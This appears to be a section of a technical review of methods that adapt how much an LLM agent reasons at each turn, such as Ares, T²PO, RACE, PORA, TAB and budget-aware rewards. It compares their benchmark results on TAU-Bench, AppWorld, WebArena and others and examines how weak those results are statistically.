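### Results on three agent benchmarks

The researchers also tested Ares on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent answers research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, and on WebArena, where it operates working copies of websites. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of reasoning tokens per task.

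| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Ares, labels only | Ares, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench, retail | 35.0%, 223 | 47.3%, 1,198 | 54.8%, 8,756 | 54.8%, 5,677 | 58.5%, 4,141 |
| TAU-Bench, airline | 32.0%, 250 | 42.0%, 1,961 | 38.0%, 17,472 | 36.0%, 13,577 | 42.0%, 2,653 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 8.0%, 332 | 34.0%, 3,590 | 42.7%, 12,276 | 41.3%, 6,781 | – |
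| WebArena | 37.4%, 520 | 42.6%, 4,170 | 45.0%, 21,424 | 46.5%, 11,723 | – |

In the retail tests, the largest saving without a loss of accuracy is 52.7%, after reinforcement learning. With labels alone, the saving is 35%.

However, high effort is a weak baseline because medium effort uses far fewer tokens. A simple alternative is to run a random subset of tasks entirely at medium effort and the rest entirely at high effort. At the same token use as Ares trained only on labels, this mixture would score 51.7% on the retail tasks, 37.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and 43.7% on WebArena. Ares scores three to four points higher, but this could be due to chance because each benchmark has only 115 to 150 tasks. After reinforcement learning, its lead on the retail tasks grows to eight points.

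On the airline tasks, the router had no advantage over a fixed setting. Trained on labels only, it did worse than medium effort and used seven times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning cut its use of high effort from over half of the steps to under a fifth. It then matched medium effort at 42.0% but still used 35% more tokens.

The retail router, trained with labels on the 20B model, also worked with the larger gpt-oss-120b. It scored 65.2% with 3,729 tokens, compared with 67.8% and 4,856 tokens at high effort. A random mixture of medium and high effort would score about 66.1% with the same number of tokens as the router, although Yang, Hou and colleagues call the router's result strong generalisation.

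The router's choices look sensible. On WebArena, it mostly chose low effort for the first three steps, such as opening a forum, and chose high effort more often later. It chose high effort most often when the agent went back from a wrong page or changed its plan.

### The reliance on one reference action

Ares judges effort by whether the agent repeats the reference action. For tool calls, the tool and its main parameters must match. For searches, a language model is used to check whether the agent's query means the same as the reference query. The rule is strictest for WebArena, where the action must be identical, including the element the agent clicks.

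An agent can often reach the same page through a menu or a search box. Suppose both routes are equally good and the agent picks one at random. It then matches the reference half the time at every effort level. It has a 12.5% chance of matching three times in a row and a 50% chance of matching at least twice in three tries, the two criteria the paper describes. The label for such a step is mostly noise, even though low effort would have been enough.

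Ares's labels may also be biased towards high effort. When the reference comes from the agent's own high-effort run, high effort is more likely to reproduce it. If low effort tends to take a different but equally good route, Ares labels the step as needing more thought.

The labels can also be too low. The shortest successful trajectory may include a lucky guess, such as a first search that happened to find the right document. If the model makes the same guess at low effort, the step is labelled as needing little thinking, which would be misleading for a similar task where the guess is wrong. The reinforcement learning stage may have helped so much partly because it rewards success on the whole task, which doesn't require matching a reference.

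A better test would have the agent take the alternative action and finish the task from there, repeating this several times. The label would then depend on the chance of success rather than on resemblance to one trajectory. This would take far more computation, and actions in the real world can't always be repeated from the same starting point.

### An action is not an answer

Methods that stop reasoning once the model is confident need a trial answer to score, but a model halfway through a search for a thermometer has no answer to give yet. Software could ask it for a trial action instead, but confidence in an action means something different from confidence in an answer.

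Suppose the thermometer is equally likely to be in any of four unopened rooms, and the agent gives each a probability of 25%. If an action such as "go to kitchen" has three tokens and only the last is uncertain, DEER's confidence score is $(1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75$. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would continue thinking. Requiring trial actions to agree would usually keep it thinking too, because three random choices among four rooms all match only about 6% of the time.

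Yet any of the four actions is fine, and opening a door can reveal where the thermometer is, while more thinking cannot. For a single question, further thinking is the only way to reduce uncertainty, but an agent can often reduce it with less effort by acting. High uncertainty about the next action may therefore be a reason to stop thinking.

In the opposite case, the agent is sure of an action it should not take, such as cancelling the wrong order. Intermediate actions have no answer key, and their consequences may become clear only many steps later. The agent also cannot safely test an irreversible action by trying it. CogRouter avoids the problem in training by scoring only actions from trajectories that eventually succeeded, but an agent at work does not yet know whether its trajectory will succeed.

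Low entropy is also not a reliable sign of a right answer when a model uses tools. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded token probabilities from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B as they worked on mathematics and science questions with several agent programs. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the run ended with a right or a wrong answer. Some long, wrong runs had low average entropy throughout.

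This is plausible, because a tool result gives the model something definite to copy. If a program with a bug prints 55, the model may repeat 55 with near certainty. A rule that stops thinking when entropy is low would then tend to stop just after a tool result, which is when the agent should check whether the result makes sense.

Zhou and colleagues computed entropy only from the most likely tokens. Their questions had final answers, which made conditions easier for stopping signals than a household task or a repair would. They do not report how well an entropy-based stopping rule would perform.

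A reliable signal would be valuable, because failed attempts can use most of the tokens. When Gemma worked on hard questions through OpenClaw, one of the agent programs, failed attempts produced 89.8% of the output. The longest tenth of all attempts produced 62.2% of the output, and none of them reached a correct answer.

### Stopping when uncertainty stops changing

In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapt token-level stopping to agents during reinforcement learning. They note that a turn in a longer task usually has no well-defined accuracy of its own, so they base the decision to stop on whether further thinking is still changing the model's uncertainty rather than on whether the planned action is right.

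The software computes a signal $M_t$ at each token, which combines entropy with a confidence score based on the most likely tokens. After a minimum length, it closes the thinking block when the average change over a recent window falls below a threshold:

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} |M_{t-i} - M_{t-i-1}| < \varepsilon$$

It then inserts the marker that begins an action, so the agent has to act. A maximum length applies if the signal never settles.

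Like EAT, this rule can stop a model that is still uncertain. If $M_t$ runs 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.60, the average change is about 0.013, which is below a threshold of 0.02, so the thinking ends. This is right in the search for the thermometer, because the agent stops comparing four equally good rooms and opens a door.

A second rule averages the signal over each turn. If the average has barely changed since the previous turn, the software discards the new turn and generates another. This is meant to break loops in which the agent repeats a failed approach, but two routine steps in a row, such as opening two doors, may also have similar averages even when nothing is wrong.

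Wang and colleagues tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on ALFWorld. Trained with T²PO, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 81.6% of WebShop tasks and 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks. GiGPO, which supplies the credit assignment for T²PO, reached 73.8% and 80.5%. T²PO's results also varied much less between training runs on WebShop, and reducing such variation was the method's main purpose.

The separate contributions of the two rules are harder to interpret. On WebShop, success was 73.3% with only the rule for turns, which resamples them, and 63.7% with only the rule for tokens, which stops the thinking early. The second figure is ten points below GiGPO's, so stopping early helped only when combined with resampling.

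A fixed limit on thinking also came close to the full method, at 79.2%, while a reward for short answers did much worse, at 65.9%. Much of the benefit of controlling length in this setting may therefore come from a sensible limit, and only a little from adjusting it to the model's uncertainty.

### No threshold fits every task

Even when a signal is useful, the level at which thinking is worthwhile can differ between tasks. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on TAU-Bench by switching thinking on or off at each turn for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

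Their signal comes from the model's hidden state $h_t$ at the end of each new input. It compares the direction of the latest change with the direction of the one before:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{(h_t - h_{t-1})\cdot(h_{t-1} - h_{t-2})}{\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|\,\|h_{t-1} - h_{t-2}\|}$$

The value $\kappa_t$ is 1 if the state keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if it reverses completely. Reversals were stronger on average in runs that failed, so the method turns thinking on when $\kappa_t$ falls below a threshold. Thinking is always on for the first two turns because the formula needs three states.

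The table gives the success rates and the threshold that the researchers used in each setting.

| Setting | Never thinks | Always thinks | Thinks on first two turns | Thinks when κ is low | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, retail | 28.6% | 30.7% | 36.1% | 39.7% | −0.20 |
| 14B, airline | 19.6% | 35.6% | 34.8% | 38.4% | −0.15 |
| 32B, retail | 34.7% | 38.4% | 40.5% | 44.2% | −0.15 |
| 32B, airline | 13.6% | 36.4% | 28.0% | 35.2% | −0.10 |

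Liang and colleagues report an average gain from 24.1% with no thinking to 39.6% with selective thinking. The higher figure uses the better of two signals in each setting. Always thinking averages 35.3%, so choosing when to think adds about four points.

The best threshold depends on both the model and the type of task. A small error in the threshold lowers success only slightly. For the 14B model on retail tasks, a threshold of −0.15 gave a success rate of 38.8%, compared with 39.7% at the best threshold, but at −0.25 the rate fell to 36.3%. Liang and colleagues suggest estimating the threshold from the difference in $\kappa$ between successful and failed runs, but that requires a set of runs with known outcomes for each new model and domain.

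Rules based on the type of action transfer even less well. With the 14B model on retail tasks, thinking before the agent looked something up gave 39.3%, and thinking before it replied to the customer gave 29.0%. On airline tasks the order reversed, with 35.2% for lookups and 37.2% for replies, so a rule tuned on retail tasks would have picked the worse action to think before.

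## When thinking affects later turns and turns share a budget

As an invented example, suppose an agent has to move a meeting in a calendar that contains two conflicting records. If it thinks for 200 tokens, it changes the wrong record and then needs two repairs of 800 tokens each, for a total of 1,800 tokens. If it thinks for 1,200 tokens, it notices the conflict and changes the right record the first time. The meeting ends up in the right place either way. Longer thinking can therefore look wasteful in its own turn, where it takes six times as many tokens without improving the final accuracy, and still save tokens over the whole task.

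The example violates the assumption that questions are independent and do not share a budget. In an agent's task, thinking in one turn changes how many turns follow and what they require. The longer thought uses 1,000 extra tokens and the repairs use 1,600, so thinking longer saves tokens on average if it prevents the repairs more than 62.5% of the time.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a planning agent splits up a question and passes the parts to helper agents, which search the web, run code or read files. All of the agents used Qwen3-8B. Letting the planner think reduced the average number of turns from 3.6 to 2.0 and the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. The saved turns made up for most of the thinking time, so the average question took only 0.6 seconds longer. Letting the helpers think saved no turns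 and added 6.1 seconds.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, it was 12.7% without thinking, 15.8% when only the helpers thought and 23.0% when only the planner did. Some of the saved turns were not repairs, because a planner that thinks can also answer some questions without help.

### Thinking in place of acting

An agent can also think when it should be looking. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this error in 4,018 trajectories (3,908 by the count in their results section) from 19 models that tried to fix real software faults. They use "overthinking" in a special sense, for relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. They describe three patterns:

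- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps extending its plan and hardly acts on it.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it predicts the outcome, without checking.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for these patterns, without information on whether the fix had worked. Among reasoning models, a one-point higher average score went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. This comparison between models is weak evidence that the patterns cause failure, because poor code comprehension could lead a model both to fail more often and to fall back on its own predictions.

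A comparison between runs of the same model is more convincing. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the faults at low effort, for $400, and 29.1% at high effort, for $1,400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3% for $800, excluding the cost of the judge that scored the runs. The judge's scores may also reflect general signs of failure, such as an agent giving up, so the gain may not come from avoiding overthinking itself.

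The score does not measure how long a model thinks. o1 scored higher at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43), so a tighter token budget would probably not have solved its problem. The format of the actions made a much larger difference: when o1 used its built-in function calling instead of writing its actions as text, its score fell to 1.05 and it fixed 47.7% of the faults. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents make this error.

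### One thought, several actions

If an early thought contains a good plan, the agent may not need to think again for several turns. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld in which the agent has to make violet paint. The agent first reasons that it should mix red and blue, and tries to pick up the red paint. The simulation returns a message that liquids can't be picked up. After a second, shorter thought, the agent pours the red paint into a cup. It then adds the blue paint, mixes the two and completes the task without thinking again.

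One study measured how long a thought remains useful. It took successful trajectories from Qwen3.5-9B and deleted all the thinking after a chosen turn, but kept the actions and results. It then sampled four new actions at each later turn and counted how many matched the original action at that turn. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others supported several.

Sampling actions for every turn takes a lot of computation, so their training method, RACE, uses a substitute. Let $\ell(a_j \mid h)$ be the average log-probability of the tokens of action $a_j$ given a history $h$. The drop caused by deleting thoughts is

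$$d_j = \ell(a_j \mid \text{history with the thoughts}) - \ell(a_j \mid \text{history without them})$$

The model could still reproduce actions with small drops, but often could not reproduce those with large drops. Computing $d_j$ doesn't require generating new text, because the model only scores existing actions.

RACE then goes through a successful trajectory from the second turn onwards:

1. It deletes the thought at the current turn.
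2. It recomputes the log-probabilities of the current action and every later action.
3. If none has dropped by more than 0.001, the thought stays deleted. Otherwise RACE restores it.
4. It moves to the next turn, keeping the deletions it has already made.

The limit is strict, because a drop of 0.001 lowers the typical probability of a token by only about 0.1%, for example from 90.0% to 89.9%. CogRouter also uses the log-probability of a known action to decide how much thinking a step needs, but it uses only the action in the same step. RACE, by contrast, would keep a thought that doesn't help the current action but supports one five turns later.

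The test can still undervalue some plans. Suppose the agent thinks, "If there is no thermometer in the workshop, I will try the kitchen", and then finds one in the workshop. Deleting the plan to try the kitchen would not change any later action, although it would have been useful in a run where the workshop had no thermometer.

RACE first trains the model on successful trajectories with the unnecessary thoughts removed. Then, during reinforcement learning, it applies the same test to the model's own successful runs. GRPO gives no credit to thoughts that fail the test, and an additional loss term trains the model to close the thinking block immediately at those turns.

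### AdaptThink on the same tasks

Cheng and colleagues also trained AdaptThink, which gives a model a bonus for skipping thinking, on the same agent tasks. As in the comparison with CogRouter, the bonus depends on the share of turns without thinking, but here it is given only for successful runs. The table compares AdaptThink with RACE and with ordinary GRPO after fine-tuning on complete reasoning. In AppWorld, the agent uses simulated apps such as email and music players, and in DeepSearch it answers questions with a search tool. Each cell shows the success rate, then the average number of thinking tokens per task.

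| Benchmark | Before training | AdaptThink | Ordinary GRPO | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 18.5%, 2,210 | 64.5%, 1,252 | 74.6%, 2,073 | 73.3%, 1,403 |
| WebShop | 15.6%, 2,713 | 44.6%, 748 | 52.0%, 2,702 | 53.4%, 535 |
| AppWorld | 46.2%, 3,134 | 68.7%, 2,381 | 65.3%, 3,545 | 65.1%, 1,900 |
| DeepSearch | 29.3%, 1,281 | 33.5%, 1,481 | 35.8%, 2,163 | 35.0%, 822 |

AdaptThink transfers only partly to agents. It used 32% to 72% fewer thinking tokens than ordinary GRPO, but its success rate was 10 points lower on ScienceWorld and 7 points lower on WebShop. It did slightly worse than GRPO on DeepSearch and slightly better on AppWorld, but both differences are small enough to be chance. RACE beat AdaptThink by about 9 points on both ScienceWorld and WebShop. The paper doesn't make clear whether the two methods started from the same fine-tuned model, so part of RACE's lead may come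 from a better starting model.

RACE succeeded about as often as ordinary GRPO, so checking later actions mainly saves tokens. It saved 32% on ScienceWorld, 80% on WebShop, 46% on AppWorld and 62% on DeepSearch. On ScienceWorld, the trained model skipped thinking on 70% of turns and thought for longer on the others than it had before reinforcement learning. On DeepSearch, it skipped thinking on only 6% of turns, so most of the 62% saving must come from shorter thoughts.

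One variant's results suggest that even RACE keeps more thinking than some tasks need. When GRPO also gave credit to the unnecessary thoughts, the model used only 609 tokens on ScienceWorld and still succeeded on 73.0% of tasks. The same change lowered success on WebShop from 53.4% to 46.0%, and on AppWorld from 65.1% to 56.8%.

### Comparing two futures from the same state

RACE and Ares both judge thinking by a fixed series of actions. Ares labels each step with the least effort that reproduces a known action. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the actions change. During training, it copies the state of a half-finished task, including the environment, memory and remaining budget. One copy gets a short thinking allowance for the next turn, usually 128 tokens, and the other gets a long one, usually 1,024. Both then follow the same policy until the task ends.

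If $Y$ is the quality of the final result and $C$ is all the processing from that turn to the end, each pair of runs gives two numbers:

$$q = Y_{\text{long}} - Y_{\text{short}}, \qquad g = \frac{C_{\text{short}} - C_{\text{long}}}{\max(C_{\text{short}},\, C_{\text{long}})}$$

In the calendar example, $q = 0$ because both runs succeed, and $g = (1{,}800 - 1{,}200)/1{,}800 = 0.33$, so the long thought counts as a saving. A small network, the controller, learns to predict $q$ and $g$ from what the agent has already seen, so the finished system doesn't have to run both versions.

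The controller also has to consider what the long thought leaves for later turns. Let $B$ be the total thinking budget, $b$ the part that remains, and $N$ the number of turns left, including the current one. Two measures of pressure are

$$O = \frac{1024 - 128}{b}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad H = \frac{\max\big(0,\; 128(N-1) - (b - 1024)\big)}{B}$$

(The published version also keeps both between 0 and 1, and handles the case where less than 1,024 tokens remain.) $O$ compares the extra tokens with what remains. $H$ is positive only if a long thought now would leave too little for a short thought in every later turn. The agent thinks at length when

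$$\hat q + 0.05\,\hat g - p_O\, O - p_H\, H \ge 0$$

where $\hat q$ and $\hat g$ are the predictions and $p_O$ and $p_H$ are prices that the controller learns.

In the calendar example, suppose the total budget is 8,192 tokens and the weights on $O$ and $H$ are both 0.05, their value at the start of training. The predicted saving gives a benefit of $0.05 \times 0.33 = 0.017$. With the whole budget and 20 turns left, $O$ is 0.10 and $H$ is 0, so the penalty is 0.005, which is less than the benefit, and the agent thinks at length. With 2,000 tokens and 10 turns left, $O$ is 0.40 and $H$ is 0.02, so the penalty is 0.021, which is more than the benefit, and the agent thinks briefly. A fixed penalty per token could not produce both decisions, because the benefit is the same in both cases.

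### PORA and Certaindex

Yan and colleagues compared PORA with several existing methods, including Certaindex, which stops thinking when successive trial answers agree. They also ran their own agent with the same allowance at every turn. In the memory tests, the agent answers questions about earlier conversations, which it has to store and look up in one of three ways. The retail tasks come from TAU-Bench, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

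| Benchmark | Tasks | Certaindex | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 417 | 4.1% | – | – | 30.9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 73.4% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Retail | 40 | 72.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 126 | 39.7% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Memory, key–value | 155 | 41.9% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector | 155 | 15.5% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
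| Memory, summary | 155 | 25.8% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |

The AppWorld gap is weaker evidence against stopping on agreement in agents than it looks, because it compares whole agents and not just stopping rules. PORA's agent checks its programs against the applications' documentation and has set phases for gathering evidence, making changes and repairing errors. There is no AppWorld run of that agent with a fixed allowance, so it is unclear how much of the 30.9% comes from PORA's choices of thinking length. On MATH-500, Certaindex scored 18 points below PORA's agent with the short allowance throughout, so much of its deficit there must come from something other than the choice of thinking length. DORA, a method that divides computation between several attempts, also scored 4.1% on AppWorld.

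The researchers had to adapt Certaindex for the vector and summary memory tests. The model could think for at most 128 tokens per action. It was prompted for a trial action every 64 tokens and stopped thinking after two that agreed. Since the second trial action came at the 128-token limit, the rule could not save any thinking in these two tests, but the model still had to generate the trial actions.

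The fixed allowances are a fairer comparison. PORA beat the short allowance in all six settings and the long one in five, often by a small margin. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 93 problems to the long allowance's 92 and used half as many tokens. On the retail tasks, it completed one more task out of 40 than either fixed allowance. Its clearest lead was on vector memory, but the 155 questions came from only five scenarios, too few to rule out chance. With two other models, the differences were smaller and PORA sometimes did worse than a fixed allowance.

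Even PORA's lead on AppWorld is uncertain. It scores 3.6 points higher than Plan and Budget, the best of the other methods with a complete run, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.5 to 7.7.

The training samples for some controllers are also tiny. The final AppWorld controller learned from 12 pairs of runs and then from another 10, and the long and short runs differed in quality in only 2 of those 10. The evidence is better for LiveCodeBench, where the controller learned from 2,397 pairs. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the measured differences between states before training, the controller solved 83 problems instead of 93, so the differences seem to contain information about when a longer thought helps.

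There is less evidence that the prices matter. The researchers replayed 6,245 decisions from AppWorld and removed one part of the formula at a time. Removing the prices changed 3 of the allowances, compared with 1,002 when they removed the predicted quality. On vector memory, halving the prices lowered success from 81.3% to 72.9% and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%, though both drops could again be due to chance. The prices may have little effect because the agent's own rules already limit the number of long thoughts and reserve some of them for repairs.

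### A budget shared between sub-questions

Jali, Nayak and Joshi (2026), in *Not All Turns Are Equally Hard*, train a separate model to divide a budget between turns. Their method, TAB, works on mathematics problems. One model splits the problem into two to five sub-questions, a second gives each sub-question a budget of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and a third answers it. If $b_t$ is the budget for turn $t$ and $B$ the budget for the problem, the second model learns to maximise

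$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda \max\Big(0,\; \sum_t b_t - B\Big)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.001$. Going over budget by 1,000 tokens therefore cancels the reward for a right answer, while tokens within the budget are free. In training, the formula uses the tokens that the third model actually wrote, not the ones it was allowed.

A mistake in an early turn can make later turns fail. With a fixed budget of 512 tokens per turn, a model solving an equation with nested square roots ran out of tokens while squaring both sides. It wrote down a wrong simplification and eventually concluded that there was no solution, using 3,198 tokens in total. TAB gave that step 1,024 tokens, and the model solved the problem using 3,548 in total.

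The next table shows the published results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column estimates the accuracy of choosing at random between the two nearest fixed budgets, with probabilities set so that average token use matches TAB's.

| TAB's budget per problem | Tokens used | TAB | Random choice, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,586 | 53.6% | 51.9% |
| 5,000 | 3,556 | 58.5% | 53.7% |
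| 8,000 | 5,606 | 62.7% | 58.3% |
| 10,000 | 7,798 | 65.8% | 61.3% |

TAB gains four to five points at the three larger budgets and less at the smallest, where there is little budget to move between turns. Training does not change the model that answers the sub-questions, so the gains come from allocating the budget better, not from a model that has become better at answering. Some of the single-turn comparisons mix these two effects.

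Knowing the later sub-questions in advance sometimes helps. With a budget of 10,000, a version of TAB that sees all the sub-questions used about an eighth fewer tokens than ordinary TAB, at almost the same accuracy. But with a budget of 8,000, it used 12% more tokens and was only 0.6 points more accurate.

These tasks have several turns and a shared budget, but they lack other features of an agent's work. The first model fixes the sub-questions at the start, so neither good thinking nor a mistake can change the number of turns. The model also receives no unexpected tool results and no feedback about its errors. Jali and colleagues leave agents with tools to future work.

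### Eleven ways to reward an agent with a budget

A separate controller may be unnecessary if the agent can learn to manage its own budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, Apple and Oxford, 2026) tests this with Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The budget limits tokens, application calls or turns on AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI, a simple grid world. The agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn.

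Agents that were told their budget still often failed to complete tasks within it. With a budget of 36 steps on AppWorld, the untrained 9B model succeeded within budget on 37% of tasks and the untrained 4B model on 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often exceeded the budget.

The researchers compared that training with ten rewards that take the budget into account. Let $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $c$ be the amount spent divided by the budget, so that $c > 1$ means overspending. One reward, Gate-Neg, gives every run that overspends the same penalty:

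$$R\cdot\mathbf{1}[c \le 1] - \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$$

Another, Sigmoid-Gate, has a penalty that grows with the overspending:

$$R + 1 - 2\,\sigma\big(2\max(0,\, c-1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For some typical runs, they give:

| Run | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 |
| Success, 20% over budget | −1 | 0.80 |
| Success at twice the budget | −1 | 0.24 |
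| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, 20% over budget | −1 | −0.20 |

Gate-Neg gives an agent a higher reward for giving up than for finishing slightly late, while Sigmoid-Gate gives a higher reward for finishing late than for giving up. Consistent with these incentives, agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets most often, while those trained with Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest rate of success within the budget.

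No reward was best in every case. Lamb and colleagues calculated how far each one fell short of the best reward at each budget, averaged over eight experiments. Dual had the smallest average shortfall, at 2.9 points. It combines a penalty that grows with the amount by which a run exceeds the budget and a learned penalty for exceeding it at all, which rises when the agent does so too often at that budget. Gate, which gives no reward to runs over budget, fell short by 3.3 points, Sigmoid-Gate by 3.8 and Gate-Neg by 6.0. Most of these comparisons use only one training run per reward, so the order of the first few could easily change.

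The gap between Gate and Trunc is larger, at 7.6 points in Gate's favour. Trunc stops a training run as soon as it reaches the budget. Gate lets the run continue but gives it no reward, so the agent also learns from what it did after the limit. Stopping at the limit saves computation during training but seems to produce a worse agent.

The trained agents also handled step and call budgets that were not used in training. The better rewards kept most of their advantage on AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar applications and on a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. Every agent sometimes exceeded its budget, so software must still enforce any strict limit.

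### Steps, calls and the tokens an agent reads

Agents learn to save different things depending on what the budget counts. When Lamb and colleagues limited the number of steps, their agents put more calls into each step. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the rewards led to about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about 1.0 after training on success alone. With 32 steps, the figure was 1.5 to 1.6. The agents could save steps without making fewer calls, so a limit on calls would not have rewarded the same behaviour.

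Putting several calls into one step resembles the rogue actions that Cuadron and colleagues count as a fault. The difference is whether the calls depend on each other. A model saves a turn by looking up a calendar and an address book together, but if it changes a record and emails everyone about the change in the same step, it saves a turn only if the change works.

Counting only thinking tokens also leaves out most of what an agent processes, because the agent rereads the conversation at every turn. PORA's agent could use at most 8,192 thinking tokens per AppWorld task but processed about 161,000 tokens in total, so thinking accounted for no more than about 5%. With at most 20 turns per task, the average was at least 8,000 tokens per turn, including some planning at the start. A long thought uses up to 896 more tokens than a short one, so by this count avoiding one turn offsets the extra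 tokens from about nine long thoughts.

The comparison changes when input and output tokens have different prices. Suppose an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, and nearly all of the 8,000 tokens are input. Avoiding a turn saves about the price of 1,600 output tokens, which is still enough to cover a long thought. If the input comes from a prompt cache at a tenth of the normal input price, avoiding the turn saves only about the price of 160 output tokens, plus the price of whatever the agent would have written in that turn. The long thought may then cost more than it saves, even though it reduces the total number of tokens.

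Token counts don't measure the harm from some mistakes. One of RACE's AppWorld tasks is to email the user's birth certificate to her husband. Checking his address takes a few dozen tokens of thinking. If the email goes to a stranger, sending another takes few more tokens, but it can't take back the first.
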